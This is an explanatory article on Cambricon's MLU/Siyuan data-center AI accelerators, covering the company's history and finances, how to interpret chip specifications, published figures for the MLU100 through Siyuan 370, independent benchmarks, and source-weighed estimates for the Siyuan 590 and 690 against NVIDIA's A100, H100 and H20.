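# Cambricon's Siyuan (MLU) data-center AI chips, from the MLU100 to the Siyuan 590 and 690

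## Cambricon and how to read an AI chip's specifications

Cambricon Technologies (寒武纪) is a Beijing company that designs processors for artificial intelligence. Its main products are accelerators, which work alongside a server's main processor and do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks. Customers use them for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Cambricon sells its data-center chips under the names MLU and Siyuan (思元). According to Cambricon's *2025年年度报告*, its annual report for 2025, these chips and the cards and servers built around them brought in 99.7% of that year's revenue of 6.5 billion yuan. The American company NVIDIA dominates the world market for AI chips, so people often describe a Cambricon chip by comparing it to the closest NVIDIA chip.

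### From a research institute to Huawei's phones

Cambricon grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cambricon's chief executive, Chen Tianshi, was a researcher there. Between 2012 and 2014, a joint team from the institute and the French research institute Inria designed four experimental accelerators for machine learning, beginning with one named DianNao, Chinese for "computer". Chen writes on his academic page that the team closed the project in 2014 and that by August 2016 he was running Cambricon.

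Chen and an asset-management company, Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, put up the first 900,000 yuan of capital and registered the business on 15 March 2016, according to Cambricon's *财务报表附注* (2025), the notes to its audited accounts. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Cambricon Seeks USD368 Million via Star Market IPO* identifies the institute as Zhongke Suanyuan's owner and Chen's brother Yunji as a co-founder. After Cambricon listed in Shanghai in July 2020, Zhongke Suanyuan still held 16.41% of the shares, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

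At first Cambricon sold processor designs, not chips. According to its share-offering document, *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), a customer paid a fixed fee for a design and for help fitting it into a larger chip, then a royalty on each chip sold. Huawei, the most important customer, used the first design, the Cambricon-1A, in the Kirin 970, the processor of its Mate 10 phone, and the next one, the 1H, in the Kirin 980. Cambricon says its designs are in more than 100 million phones and other devices. Each sale cost almost nothing to deliver. The Shanghai Stock Exchange lists 2018 revenue of 117 million yuan and direct costs of 0.12 million. But Cambricon spent about twice that revenue on research and development, and it lost 41 million yuan that year.

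Cambricon also depended on one buyer. CnTechPost's *IPO prospectus unveils Cambricon's mystery* (2020) gives Huawei's share of revenue as 98.34% in 2017 and 97.63% in 2018. Then Huawei designed its own AI processor for the Kirin 990, and its share fell to 14.34% in 2019. The share fell that far partly because Cambricon's total revenue almost quadrupled, to 444 million yuan, while Huawei's payments fell from about 114 million yuan to 64 million. Nearly half of the 2019 total came from one computing center for a district of the city of Zhuhai. Total revenue did fall in the first quarter of 2020, by 18.91%. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Technologies’ Star Market IPO Application Approved* attributes most of that fall to lower license income from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit.

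Cambricon had started on data-center chips before Huawei left. It unveiled the MLU100 in May 2018, and Lenovo and the Chinese server maker Sugon showed machines that used it. Selling chips costs more than licensing designs. Cambricon designs the chips and pays other firms to make the wafers, package the chips and assemble the boards. Its gross margin fell from 99.90% in 2018 to 68.19% in 2019, and it made no annual profit until 2025. By then, licensing and software together brought in just 2.3 million yuan. Growth has continued since, and Jon Peddie Research's *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (2026) reports revenue of 9.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026.

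The table lists the data-center chips. Most of its years and uses come from ZOMI's 2023 lecture slides, *寒武纪の产品形态*. The 290 has two dates because Cambricon was testing samples in March 2020 but did not show the chip publicly until January 2021, when CnTechPost covered it in *Cambricon's first AI training chip starts mass production with TSMC's 7nm process* (2021).

| Chip | Year | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
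| MLU100 (Siyuan 100) | 2018 | Inference |
| Siyuan 270 | 2019 | Inference |
| Siyuan 290 | 2020; shown publicly January 2021 | Training, also inference |
| Siyuan 370 | 2021 | Training, also inference |
| Siyuan 590 | 2023, uncertain | Training |
| Siyuan 690 | No official date | No official description |

A number such as 290 can refer to a chip (Siyuan 290) or to the product Cambricon builds on it (MLU290). The company's own lists of its chips stop at the 370.

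### Five quantities

Most comparisons of accelerators use five numbers, the first of which is the peak rate. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and a chip has a fixed number of circuits for this. The peak rate is the number of circuits times the operations each completes per clock tick times the clock speed. It is a calculated upper limit, which makers state in trillions of operations per second, written as TOPS for integers and TFLOPS for floating-point numbers. *Cambricon, Makers of Huawei's Kirin NPU IP, Build A Big AI Chip* (Cutress, 2018) lists the MLU100 at 128 TOPS at 1.0 GHz and 166.4 TOPS at 1.3 GHz, so a 30% faster clock raises the peak rate by exactly 30%.

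A peak rate means little without its number format. INT8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer, which is compact but imprecise, and suits some inference. Training commonly uses FP16 and BF16, which are 16-bit floating-point formats. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but is less precise. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so NVIDIA rates its A100 accelerator at 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and 624 TOPS in INT8. Mistaking the INT8 rate for the FP16 rate makes such a chip look twice as fast as it is. *Cambricon Unveils its First AI Chip for Cloud Computing* (Lu, 2018) lists the MLU100 at "128 TFLOPS", but that is its INT8 rate, mislabeled as floating-point. Cutress gives its 16-bit rate as 64 TFLOPS.

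Sparsity is a second reason a quoted rate may be doubled. If a developer sets some of a model's parameters to zero in a suitable pattern, the A100 can skip the multiplications by zero. For such models, NVIDIA doubles the INT8, FP16 and BF16 rates of the chip's matrix circuits, called tensor cores, which brings the INT8 figure to 1,248 TOPS. The dense rate, which assumes no such zeros, is safer to compare because many models lack the required pattern. Cambricon's early figures need the same care because, according to Cutress, all the MLU100's peak rates assume sparse data.

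Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines whether a model fits on a chip. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 140 GB at 16 bits, so an 80 GB A100 can hold only the 8-bit version.

Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can read from or write to its memory each second. It depends heavily on the type of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips right beside the processor. It is fast but expensive and scarce. LPDDR5, a type common in phones, is cheaper and slower.

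When a model is too big for one chip, several chips share the work and exchange results, and chip-to-chip bandwidth limits how quickly they can do so. An NVIDIA A100 has 600 GB/s of bandwidth over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, and 64 GB/s over PCIe 4.0, the standard server slot. Cambricon's counterpart to NVLink is MLU-Link. Makers usually add both directions together in these figures, so comparing one chip's one-way figure with another's two-way figure will be off by a factor of two.

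The last quantity is power, in watts, which is how much heat the server must be able to remove and roughly how much electricity the chip draws at full load. Power limits are also a reason to distrust peak rates. NVIDIA lists the same peaks for the 400-watt and 300-watt versions of the A100. By those figures the 300-watt card is a third more efficient, but it probably has to slow down sooner under a long, heavy load.

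### Why the peak rate is not the speed

Take a language model with 70 GB of weights (its stored parameters), running on one A100 with 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose that the chip must read all the weights once for each token, and that it is writing only one reply. The most it can produce is

2,039 GB/s ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second.

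TFLOPS matter little here and do not enter that calculation. With 8-bit weights, 70 GB holds 70 billion parameters. Each needs about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 140 billion operations in all. At 624 TOPS, the A100 does these in 0.22 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 34 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with ten times the peak rate and the same memory would still be limited to 29 tokens per second. Real programs are slightly slower, since NVIDIA claims at best 95% efficiency for the A100's memory, which would mean about 28.

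The peak rate matters more when the chip writes many replies at once, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them. On the figures above, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at roughly 150 simultaneous replies. In practice, memory may run out first, because the weights leave only 10 GB of the A100's 80 GB and each reply needs some working space. The peak rate also matters much more in training and in the first reading of a long prompt, since both handle many tokens together. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which raises the ceiling on speed.

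NVIDIA's tests show both situations. The A100 comes with 40 GB or 80 GB of memory. Both versions have the same processor, but the larger memory is also faster. On a language model that processed inputs in batches of 256, the 80 GB version was less than 2% faster (249 times the speed of an ordinary server processor, against 245). On a speech-recognition model that handled one stream at a time, it was 25% faster.

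### NVIDIA parts for comparison

NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020, is the most useful comparison for Cambricon's chips. It went on sale at about the same time as the Siyuan 290. The table lists dense rates. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's May 2022 data sheet. The figures for its predecessor, the V100, are second-hand, from Cutress's 2018 comparison, and a dash marks any figure missing from it. SXM modules plug into a special server board, while PCIe cards fit a standard slot.

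| Part | FP16 | INT8 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 112 TFLOPS | – | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | – | 250 W | Cutress |
| V100 SXM2 | 120 TFLOPS | – | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | – | 300 W | Cutress |
| A100 80GB PCIe | 312 TFLOPS | 624 TOPS | 80 GB | 1,935 GB/s | 600 GB/s, two cards at most | 300 W | NVIDIA |
| A100 80GB SXM | 312 TFLOPS | 624 TOPS | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W | NVIDIA |

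The V100's figure in the FP16 column is for its tensor cores. Its general-purpose circuits reach only about 30 TFLOPS in the same format, and using that number instead would make any rival look four times better. Matching an A100 is also less impressive now than it was in 2020. Jon Peddie Research places Chinese accelerators several generations behind Blackwell, a later NVIDIA line, in raw performance.

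### What each kind of source can establish

A chipmaker's specifications set upper limits on performance. If Cambricon publishes a chip's memory bandwidth, a reader can calculate the most tokens per second the chip could deliver, as above. Independent tests are needed to measure how close a working program gets to that limit, and each result applies only to the model, machine and software version tested. A slow result may reflect poor software on a good chip, and a later software version may do better.

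Company filings are the best evidence on Cambricon's finances. An outside auditor checks the accounts, and Cambricon's directors accept legal responsibility for the whole annual report. Press accounts can get the same facts wrong. CnTechPost dates the company's founding to 20 April 2016, but the audited notes and the stock exchange both give 15 March. The filings contain little detail about products, however. Cambricon reported sales of 117,436 chips and cards in 2025 without dividing them by model, and the category also covers chips for small devices outside data centers. It did not name its five largest customers, and it said it had left out information whose release could harm the business.

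Analysts' estimates fill some of these gaps and can sometimes be checked against company filings. The research firm IDC put Cambricon's 2025 shipments at about 116,000, within 2% of the company's count, which supports IDC's total but not any estimate for a single chip. Jon Peddie Research writes that one client supplied roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2025, which would be about 2.3 billion yuan. That contradicts Cambricon's filing, a more trustworthy source, which lists 1.7 billion yuan from its largest customer for the entire year.

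Numbers with no stated source are the weakest evidence. Jon Peddie Research mentions yields "near 20%" at Cambricon's manufacturer, meaning that only about one chip in five works well enough to sell, but does not identify who measured them. Reports from unnamed insiders are somewhat better, because the reporter knows who the source is and can judge whether that person would know. Readers cannot check these reports, but they can compare them with what is on record. For example, the Chinese magazine Caixin reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590 chips in advance. That is well above the total number of chips and cards Cambricon sold in 2025, so even if the order is real, most of the deliveries would have to appear in later years' sales.

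## The published chips: MLU100, 270, 290 and 370

Cambricon published specifications for its first four data-center chips, and many of the figures below come from its product manuals. The rest, mainly those for the Siyuan 290, come from lecture slides and press coverage. TSMC made at least three of the four chips (the MLU100, 290 and 370) before Cambricon lost access to TSMC's factories.

### MLU100: two clock modes and a fourfold sparsity bonus

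Cambricon launched the MLU100 on 3 May 2018, according to WikiChip's *MLU100*. TSMC made the chip on a 16-nanometer process. WikiChip Fuse's *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator* reports that Cambricon suggested thinking of the chip as a larger version of its phone designs.

The chip has two clock modes. In "balanced" mode it runs at 1.0 GHz within 80 watts, and Cambricon advertised peaks of 64 TFLOPS in FP16 and 128 TOPS in INT8. The high-performance mode raises the clock to 1.3 GHz, the peaks to 83.2 TFLOPS and 166.4 TOPS, and the power to 110 watts. Peak throughput rises 30% while power rises 37.5%, so the faster mode does slightly less work per watt.

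All four of those peaks assume sparse data. Cambricon's *MLU100-D Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2018) lists peaks without sparsity of 16 TFLOPS in FP16 and 32 TOPS in INT8 at 1 GHz, a quarter of the advertised rates. To reach the advertised rates, the chip would have to skip about three in four multiplications because they involve a zero. On a model without such zeros, the 1.3 GHz mode would peak at about 21 TFLOPS and 42 TOPS. The card has no fan, and its clock speed drops by half if the chip gets hotter than 87°C.

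NVIDIA's V100 graphics processor (GPU) was the leading data-center chip of the time. Its PCIe version has a dense FP16 peak of 112 TFLOPS, less than twice the MLU100's sparse figure but seven times its dense one. At dense FP16 peaks, the V100 delivers about twice the performance per watt (0.45 TFLOPS against 0.21), although Cambricon claimed a much better ratio than a GPU's. The MLU100 uses ordinary DDR4 server memory, which supplies 102.4 GB/s, about a ninth of the V100's bandwidth.

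### Siyuan 270: inference in low-precision integers

The next chip, the MLU270, was also rated at 128 TOPS in INT8, but this time the figure was a dense rate. Cambricon claims up to four times the previous generation's INT8 performance on non-sparse networks in its *MLU270-X Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2020). This fits the 32 TOPS in the older manual. Two versions of the card run at 1.25 GHz instead of 1 GHz and reach 160 TOPS, and all versions have a 150-watt limit.

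For the 270, Cambricon redesigned the chip around an on-chip network that connects 16 clusters of processing circuits. Dedicated hardware compresses data as it moves through the chip. The 270 is probably a 16-nanometer part. The manual does not give the manufacturing process, but ZOMI's slides list the Siyuan 220, a smaller chip with the same MLUv02 architecture, as 16-nanometer.

Cambricon intended the 270 for inference with INT8 and INT4 numbers. A trained model's parameters are usually floating-point numbers. To run the model in INT8, a developer picks a scale for each group of parameters and rounds each parameter to one of 256 evenly spaced values. INT4 allows only 16 values but needs half as much memory as INT8.

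Compact numbers help the 270 in particular because its memory bandwidth stayed at 102.4 GB/s while its dense INT8 performance quadrupled from the MLU100. To keep all its arithmetic circuits busy, the 270 has to perform 1,250 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 310 for the MLU100 and for NVIDIA's later A100. Image recognition can come partway to that ratio because it uses each weight many times across a picture. A language model writing a single reply would leave nearly all of the 270's arithmetic circuits idle.

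The 270 is rated at 128 TOPS in INT8 at 150 watts, while the V100 is rated at 112 TFLOPS in the higher-precision FP16 format at 250 watts, so the 270's higher throughput figure isn't a like-for-like advantage.

### Siyuan 290: the first training chip

The Siyuan 290 has 64 cores and uses an extended version of Cambricon's MLUv02 architecture. TSMC made it on a 7-nanometer process. The MLU290-M5 module has 32 GB of HBM2 high-bandwidth memory and draws up to 350 watts. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) describes the later Siyuan 590 as an upgrade of the 290.

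The 290 was the first Cambricon chip with MLU-Link, which provides 600 GB/s in both directions combined. *首颗7nm AI芯片有多强*, a launch report by the Chinese electronics site 华强电子网, says this is nearly 20 times the 270's chip-to-chip bandwidth. That would fit if 270 chips could communicate only through a PCIe 3.0 slot, which carries about 32 GB/s. Cambricon also sold the Xuansi 1000, a server with four 290s, and could connect chips across several servers.

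At the launch, Cambricon advertised 1,024 TOPS for the MLU290. 华强电子网 repeats the number without a format, but it is very probably an INT4 rate. ZOMI lists 256 TOPS in INT16 and 512 TOPS in INT8, and halving the number length again would double the rate to 1,024 TOPS in INT4. The launch report also puts the 290's peak at four times the 270's. The 270's peak is 128 TOPS, and four times that is 512, which matches ZOMI's INT8 rate. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, a dataset that cites Cambricon's website, also lists the MLU290-M5 at 512 TOPS in INT8. A doubled rate for sparse INT8 data would give 1,024 TOPS as well, but the launch report does not mention sparsity.

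The 290 came close to its direct contemporary, the A100, in INT8, with a peak of 512 TOPS, or 82% of the A100's dense peak of 624. Both have 600 GB/s of bandwidth between chips, and the 290's power limit is 350 watts against the A100's 400. ZOMI gives no floating-point peak for the 290, but the small Siyuan 220 runs FP16 at a twelfth of its INT8 rate. If the 290 kept that ratio, it would peak at about 43 TFLOPS in FP16, or 14% of the A100's 312. This is a rough guess, since Cambricon may have changed the ratio when it extended the architecture.

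So developers had to train with integers to use most of the 290's speed. That is harder than running a finished model with them, because integers in an array usually share one scale, while each floating-point number has its own exponent. FP16 can therefore hold 1.0 and 0.0001 in the same array, both accurate to about three digits. If the largest value in an integer array is 1.0, INT8 has steps of about 0.008 and rounds 0.0001 to zero. INT16 has much finer steps but still stores 0.0001 with an error of about 8%.

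Training constantly produces arrays like this. The gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each parameter, differ greatly in size from layer to layer and change as the model improves. Software for integer training has to keep measuring the range of each array and adjusting the scale, because small corrections disappear if the scale is too coarse and large ones get cut off if it is too fine. The chip also has to add up products in a wider format, because the sum of three of the largest INT16 products overflows a 32-bit integer. The parameters need a more precise master copy, or many small corrections will round away instead of adding up. Developers who had written their training code for FP16 or BF16 would have had to adapt and retest it.

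### Siyuan 370: floating point, chiplets and phone memory

Cambricon shifted toward floating point with the Siyuan 370, also a TSMC 7-nanometer chip. ZOMI lists the MLU370-X8 card at 96 TFLOPS in both FP16 and BF16, and 256 TOPS in INT8. FP16 thus runs at three-eighths of the INT8 rate, compared with a twelfth on the Siyuan 220. The 370 was easier to use for training code that relied on the usual number formats, but it did not fully replace the 290 because its INT8 peak is half as high.

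Cambricon also built the 370 from chiplets, with two computing dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. The main saving comes from manufacturing defects, which fall at random across a wafer and are more likely to hit a large die than a small one. In a simple model, the share of dies with no defect is

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. Suppose that D is 0.1. Then about 45% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 67% of 400 mm² dies. If the manufacturer tests the small dies first and packages only good ones, each finished pair uses up about 1,190 mm² of silicon, while each working large die uses up about 1,780 mm². The saving is a third. These are illustrative numbers, because Cambricon's *MLU370-M8 Intelligent Accelerating Card Product Manual* (2021) does not describe the chiplets. A company can also combine the same dies into different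 products without designing a new one for each. The drawbacks are more complicated packaging and slower, less efficient communication between dies than within one.

Cambricon chose LPDDR5 memory, probably because HBM was expensive and scarce, though the manual does not give a reason. The M8's memory bus is 384 bits wide, 1.5 times the width of the 270's, and each line carries data twice as fast, so bandwidth triples to 307.2 GB/s. That is still less than a sixth of the 80 GB A100's bandwidth. At these bandwidths, a language model with 14 GB of weights could generate a single reply at no more than about 22 tokens per second on the M8 and 146 on the A100.

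The table compares the four chips and lists two products for the 370. The MLU100 and 270 rates are dense, but ZOMI does not specify whether the 290 and 370 rates are. A dash means the main source does not give the figure.

| | MLU100-D | MLU270-X5 | MLU290-M5 | MLU370-X8 | MLU370-M8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 16 nm | – | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
| INT8 | 32 TOPS | 128 TOPS | 512 TOPS | 256 TOPS | – |
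| INT16 | – | – | 256 TOPS | 128 TOPS | – |
| FP16 | 16 TFLOPS | – | – | 96 TFLOPS | – |
| BF16 | – | – | – | 96 TFLOPS | – |
| FP32 | – | – | – | 24 TFLOPS | – |
| Memory | 8 or 16 GB DDR4 | 32 GB | 32 GB HBM2 | 48 GB LPDDR5 | 48 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 102.4 GB/s | 102.4 GB/s | – | – | 307.2 GB/s |
| Connection to other chips | PCIe 3.0 | PCIe 3.0 | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Power | 75 W | 150 W | 350 W | 250 W | 300 W |
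| Main source | Cambricon | Cambricon | ZOMI | ZOMI | Cambricon |

### The MLU370-X8 against the A100

The X8 came out a year after the A100, but its peak throughput is only 31% of the A100's in FP16 (96 against 312 TFLOPS) and 41% in INT8. It is also less efficient, with 0.38 FP16 TFLOPS per watt at 250 watts, against 0.78 for the 400-watt A100. Matching one A100's FP16 peak would take 3.25 X8 cards and about 810 watts, and the cards would have to share the work over links with a third of the A100's link bandwidth.

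The X8 card has two 370 chips, so this comparison sets two Cambricon chips against one from NVIDIA. But halving the X8's figures would probably understate the 370's performance. *PowerFusion* (2023), an academic paper on software for AI chips, lists a peak of 24 TFLOPS in FP32 (32-bit floating point) for the MLU370-X4, which has one 370. The X8 has the same peak, so by these figures its second chip adds memory but no peak speed. Perhaps Cambricon limits the speed of both chips to keep the card within 250 watts.

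### Independent tests

Few academic papers report measurements on these chips, and those with usable numbers mostly cover the MLU100 and the 370. Cambricon's most unusual claim for any of the four, integer training on the 290, remains largely untested by outsiders.

The most informative test of the MLU100 is in *DLFusion* (2020), by Liu, Leng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They ran five image-recognition networks on an MLU100-C3 card, which has 32 cores, and varied how many cores worked on each part of a network and how many layers the chip processed together as a block. Using all 32 cores was often slower than using fewer, because each core then had too little to do. When layers were not combined, ResNet-18 ran fastest on 4 cores and VGG-19 on 16. With both settings tuned automatically, the networks ran 3.6 to 7.9 times as fast as they did on one core with no tuning.

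Liu and colleagues found a significant gap between measured and theoretical speed but did not give it as a single percentage. Their results imply that measured speed was at most 25% of peak, even after tuning. One core can reach at most 1/32 of the chip's peak, so a network that ran 7.9 times faster than on one core reached at most 25% of it, and the network that gained only 3.6 times reached at most 11%. They also took 64 TFLOPS as the card's FP16 peak, although Cambricon's *MLU100-C Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2018) gives 16 TFLOPS without sparsity. This difference may explain some of the gap they saw, but the 25% limit holds for either peak.

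NVIDIA's chips also fall short of their peaks. In *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019), a V100 reached up to 97% of peak on matrix multiplication with its tensor cores off, but utilization was 9% to 31% lower with them on. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) examined complete training runs instead of isolated operations and found that every run left much of the hardware's capacity unused. A low share of peak on whole networks is therefore weak evidence that a chip is bad.

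Jiang, Li and Zhan (2019), in *The Pitfall of Evaluating Performance on Emerging AI Accelerators*, examined how INT8 affects accuracy and speed. Their chip, which they called "ACC-1", was almost certainly the MLU100, because it ran Cambricon's software libraries and had the same 32 cores and four memory channels. Switching from FP16 to INT8 lowered accuracy on every image-recognition model they tried, by as much as 1.388% on GoogleNet, although the loss was negligible for some models. INT8 made the chip itself faster, but some models, including Inception-V3, processed fewer images per second end to end because the server could not supply data in a balanced way. Similarly, pruning, which sets some of a model's parameters to zero, kept speeding up the chip as the number of zeros rose, but the gains for the whole system diminished. The three worked at the institute Cambricon came from, so they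 are less independent than the Shanghai group, but they reported results that were largely unfavorable to the chip.

*Improve Image Classification by Convolutional Network on Cambricon* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller test, which ran the ResNet101 network on a Cambricon system in various modes. The fastest mode was nearly three times as fast as the baseline. Like the Shanghai result, this measures the effect of settings and doesn't compare the hardware with a rival's.

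In *Research on Intra-Chip Fusion Deployment and Optimization of Embodied Intelligence Business Operator*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a robot's whole workload on one MLU370-S4, a 75-watt card with an INT8 peak of 192 TOPS. The card sharpened blurred camera images, interpreted them with a vision model and calculated the robot's movements. It took 18.7 milliseconds per frame on average and was 2.89 times as fast as NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier. The Jetson is a small computer for robots, so the result has little bearing on the A100 comparison. The team also reports 82.6% utilization of the card's computing units, but a unit can be busy without working at full speed, so the card may have run below 82.6% of its peak rate. Some of this team, too, work at the Institute of Computing Technology.

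*PowerFusion* presents a compiler, a program that turns a model into instructions for a particular chip, and tests it on seven language and image models. On an MLU370-X4, the compiled code ran on average 3.1 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and 2.3 times as fast as MagicMind, Cambricon's own tool for speeding up inference. On an A100, the same compiler beat TensorRT, NVIDIA's equivalent tool, by only 28%. MagicMind therefore reached less than half the speed shown to be possible on the 370, while TensorRT reached nearly four-fifths on the A100. Cambricon's chips are hard to program partly because code has to move data explicitly between main memory and two levels of on-chip memory, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle if a transfer is late. The compiler reduces this idle time by running several streams of work on each core, so that one can calculate while another fetches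 data.

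## The Siyuan 590 and 690: estimates, tests and software

Cambricon has published very little about its two newest data-center chips. Its 2025 annual report lists no data-center chip newer than the Siyuan 370. Yet the Donghai Securities analyst 方霁 (2025) had already named the 590 as the company's current data-center series in June 2025, in *寒武纪（688256）*. At a results briefing on 26 October 2026, investors asked about production and sales of the 690 and its adoption by large internet companies. Chairman Chen Tianshi gave no shipment figures or dates and referred them to company announcements, as 可杨 (2026) reports in *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*.

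Chen said in August 2026 that Cambricon's sixth-generation processor architecture was still in development, according to 快科技's *第六代AI处理器研发中！寒武纪官宣* (2026). The 690 may or may not belong to that generation. *国产算力芯片中军* (2025), from the Hong Kong broker First Shanghai, assigns the 590 to the fifth generation, MLUarch05. Liao's newsletter article *Inside Cambricon’s AI workload Test* (2026) describes the 690 as two dies in one package, with more than twice the 590's computing power and memory. The dies could be of roughly the 590's class, and Cambricon could then sell the 690 while the sixth generation was unfinished, though this is a guess. If the 690 is instead the first sixth-generation chip, Chen's statement is hard to reconcile with Liao's claim that the 690 reached large-scale production in early 2026.

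### How close is the 590 to an A100?

TrendForce estimates that the 590 performs 15–20% better than the 290 because it has newer HBM and more computing units, but does not specify a number format or task. Applying that gain to the 290's INT8 peak of 512 TOPS gives 589 to 614 TOPS, or 94% to 98% of the A100's 624. This agrees well with First Shanghai, which puts the 590's overall performance near the A100's and at more than twice the 370's.

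The agreement may not hold for floating point, because the 590's ratio of FP16 to INT8 speed is unknown. The table shows the results of applying three other chips' ratios to TrendForce's estimate.

| FP16 rate as a share of INT8 | Chip with this ratio | Implied 590 peak in FP16 | Share of the A100's 312 TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | Siyuan 220 | 49–51 TFLOPS | 16% |
| 3/8 | Siyuan 370 | 221–230 TFLOPS | 71–74% |
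| 1/2 | A100 | 294–307 TFLOPS | 94–98% |

The lowest ratio is unlikely. Cambricon had already moved toward floating point with the 370, and "more than twice the 370" would mean more than 192 TFLOPS if First Shanghai meant the MLU370-X8 card. Liao cites market commentary that puts the 590's effective performance at 80–90% of the A100's. Applied to FP16 peaks, that would be 250 to 281 TFLOPS, between the two higher rows. A range of about 220 to 310 TFLOPS therefore seems plausible. The three estimates may not be independent, however. First Shanghai credits company and public materials for its comparisons, and Liao doesn't name the commentators.

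TrendForce's figure makes much less sense as a measure of overall performance. If a 590 equals an A100 and is only 15–20% better than a 290, the 290 must deliver 83–87% of an A100's performance. But the 290 has 32 GB of memory against the A100's 40 or 80 GB, and its FP16 rate is probably far lower. A 590 that matched an A100 would beat the 290 by much more than 20% on a large language model in 16-bit formats.

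None of these sources gives the 590's memory capacity or bandwidth. The ZOMI Course slides mark the 590's performance as "awaited". Liao says the 690 has 196 GB of memory, more than double the 590's, which implies that the 590 has less than 98 GB.

### The 690's figures

Most claims about the 690 compare it with NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100. The standard H100 module has a dense FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, gives the same two figures for an unnamed GPU used for comparison. The table converts each claim about the 690 into an FP16 peak, although most are about performance in general.

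| Claim | Made by | Stated basis | Implied FP16 peak | Share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the 590 | First Shanghai | Its own expectation | About 624 TFLOPS, if the 590 equals an A100 | 63% |
| Comparable to the H100 | First Shanghai | Hearsay | About 989 TFLOPS | 100% |
| More than 700 TFLOPS | Liao | "Market materials" | More than 700 TFLOPS | More than 71% |
| 80–85% of the H100 | Liao | A common market target | 791–841 TFLOPS | 80–85% |

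*财经观察:寒武纪大涨,中国AI芯片加速国产化*, an August 2025 Global Times article by 李迅典, 杨沙沙 and 甄翔, also places the 690 near the H100 and above the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China. The article cites unnamed sources and gives no numbers.

These claims agree only loosely. A chip with twice the A100's peak FP16 throughput would still fall short of the H100, so First Shanghai's two statements conflict if both refer to that measure. They conflict less if they refer to memory bandwidth, because twice the bandwidth of an 80 GB A100 would be about 4.1 TB/s, 22% more than the H100's. A chip could be well behind the H100 in training but ahead of it in generating single replies, and people could describe it as "near the H100" on either basis.

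The comparison also depends on which H100 figure is used. *NeutronSparse* (2026), a paper on software for AI chips, lists the H100 at 1,600 TFLOPS and 2.0 TB/s. The 1,600 TFLOPS is probably a rounded sparse rate for the slower PCIe card, and 700 TFLOPS would be only 44% of it.

Liao is the only one of these sources to give hardware specifications for the 690, and the trail ends with the unnamed "market materials". Two of the numbers look wrong as written:

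- Liao gives the memory as 196 GB of HBM3. HBM3 normally comes in stacks of 16 or 24 GB, and 196 is a multiple of neither. Eight 24 GB stacks would make 192 GB, so 196 may be a slip.
- Liao puts the interconnect bandwidth above 890 Gbps, in gigabits. That is about 111 GB/s, less than a fifth of what the Siyuan 290 had in 2021. A writer somewhere along the chain may have confused gigabits with gigabytes, because 890 GB/s would be close to the H100's 900 GB/s.

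Neither problem shows that the 700 TFLOPS figure is false, but several sources have apparently repeated the figures without checking them against a data sheet.

Even if the claims are right, the 690 is far behind NVIDIA's Blackwell generation in arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the Blackwell B200 at 2,500 dense BF16 TFLOPS, with 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. At 700 TFLOPS, the 690 would reach 28% of the B200's peak rate. Its memory capacity would be about the same, but Liao gives no memory bandwidth for it.

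### Why beating the H20 on arithmetic may not be enough

The missing bandwidth figure matters most in the comparison with the H20. NVIDIA reduced the H20's computing speed to stay within US export limits but kept its memory fast. The H20's commonly cited specifications are 148 TFLOPS in FP16, 296 TOPS in INT8, 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. An A100 has more than twice the H20's computing speed and about half its bandwidth.

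In the earlier example of a model with 70 GB of 8-bit weights, the A100's limit for a single reply was about 29 tokens per second. The H20's limit is 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB, or about 57 tokens per second. So a 590 that matched the A100 would have a higher peak computing rate than the H20 but would generate a single reply at about half the H20's speed.

The A100 becomes faster than the H20 when the chips generate many replies at once. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 0.47 milliseconds, about twice as long as the A100. At 73 simultaneous replies, the H20's arithmetic takes about 34 milliseconds, as long as the A100 needs to read the weights, and with more replies the A100 is faster. In practice the crossover comes at a higher number of replies, because each chip must also read stored data for each reply's earlier text, which favors the H20's faster memory. The A100 is also better at processing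 long prompts.

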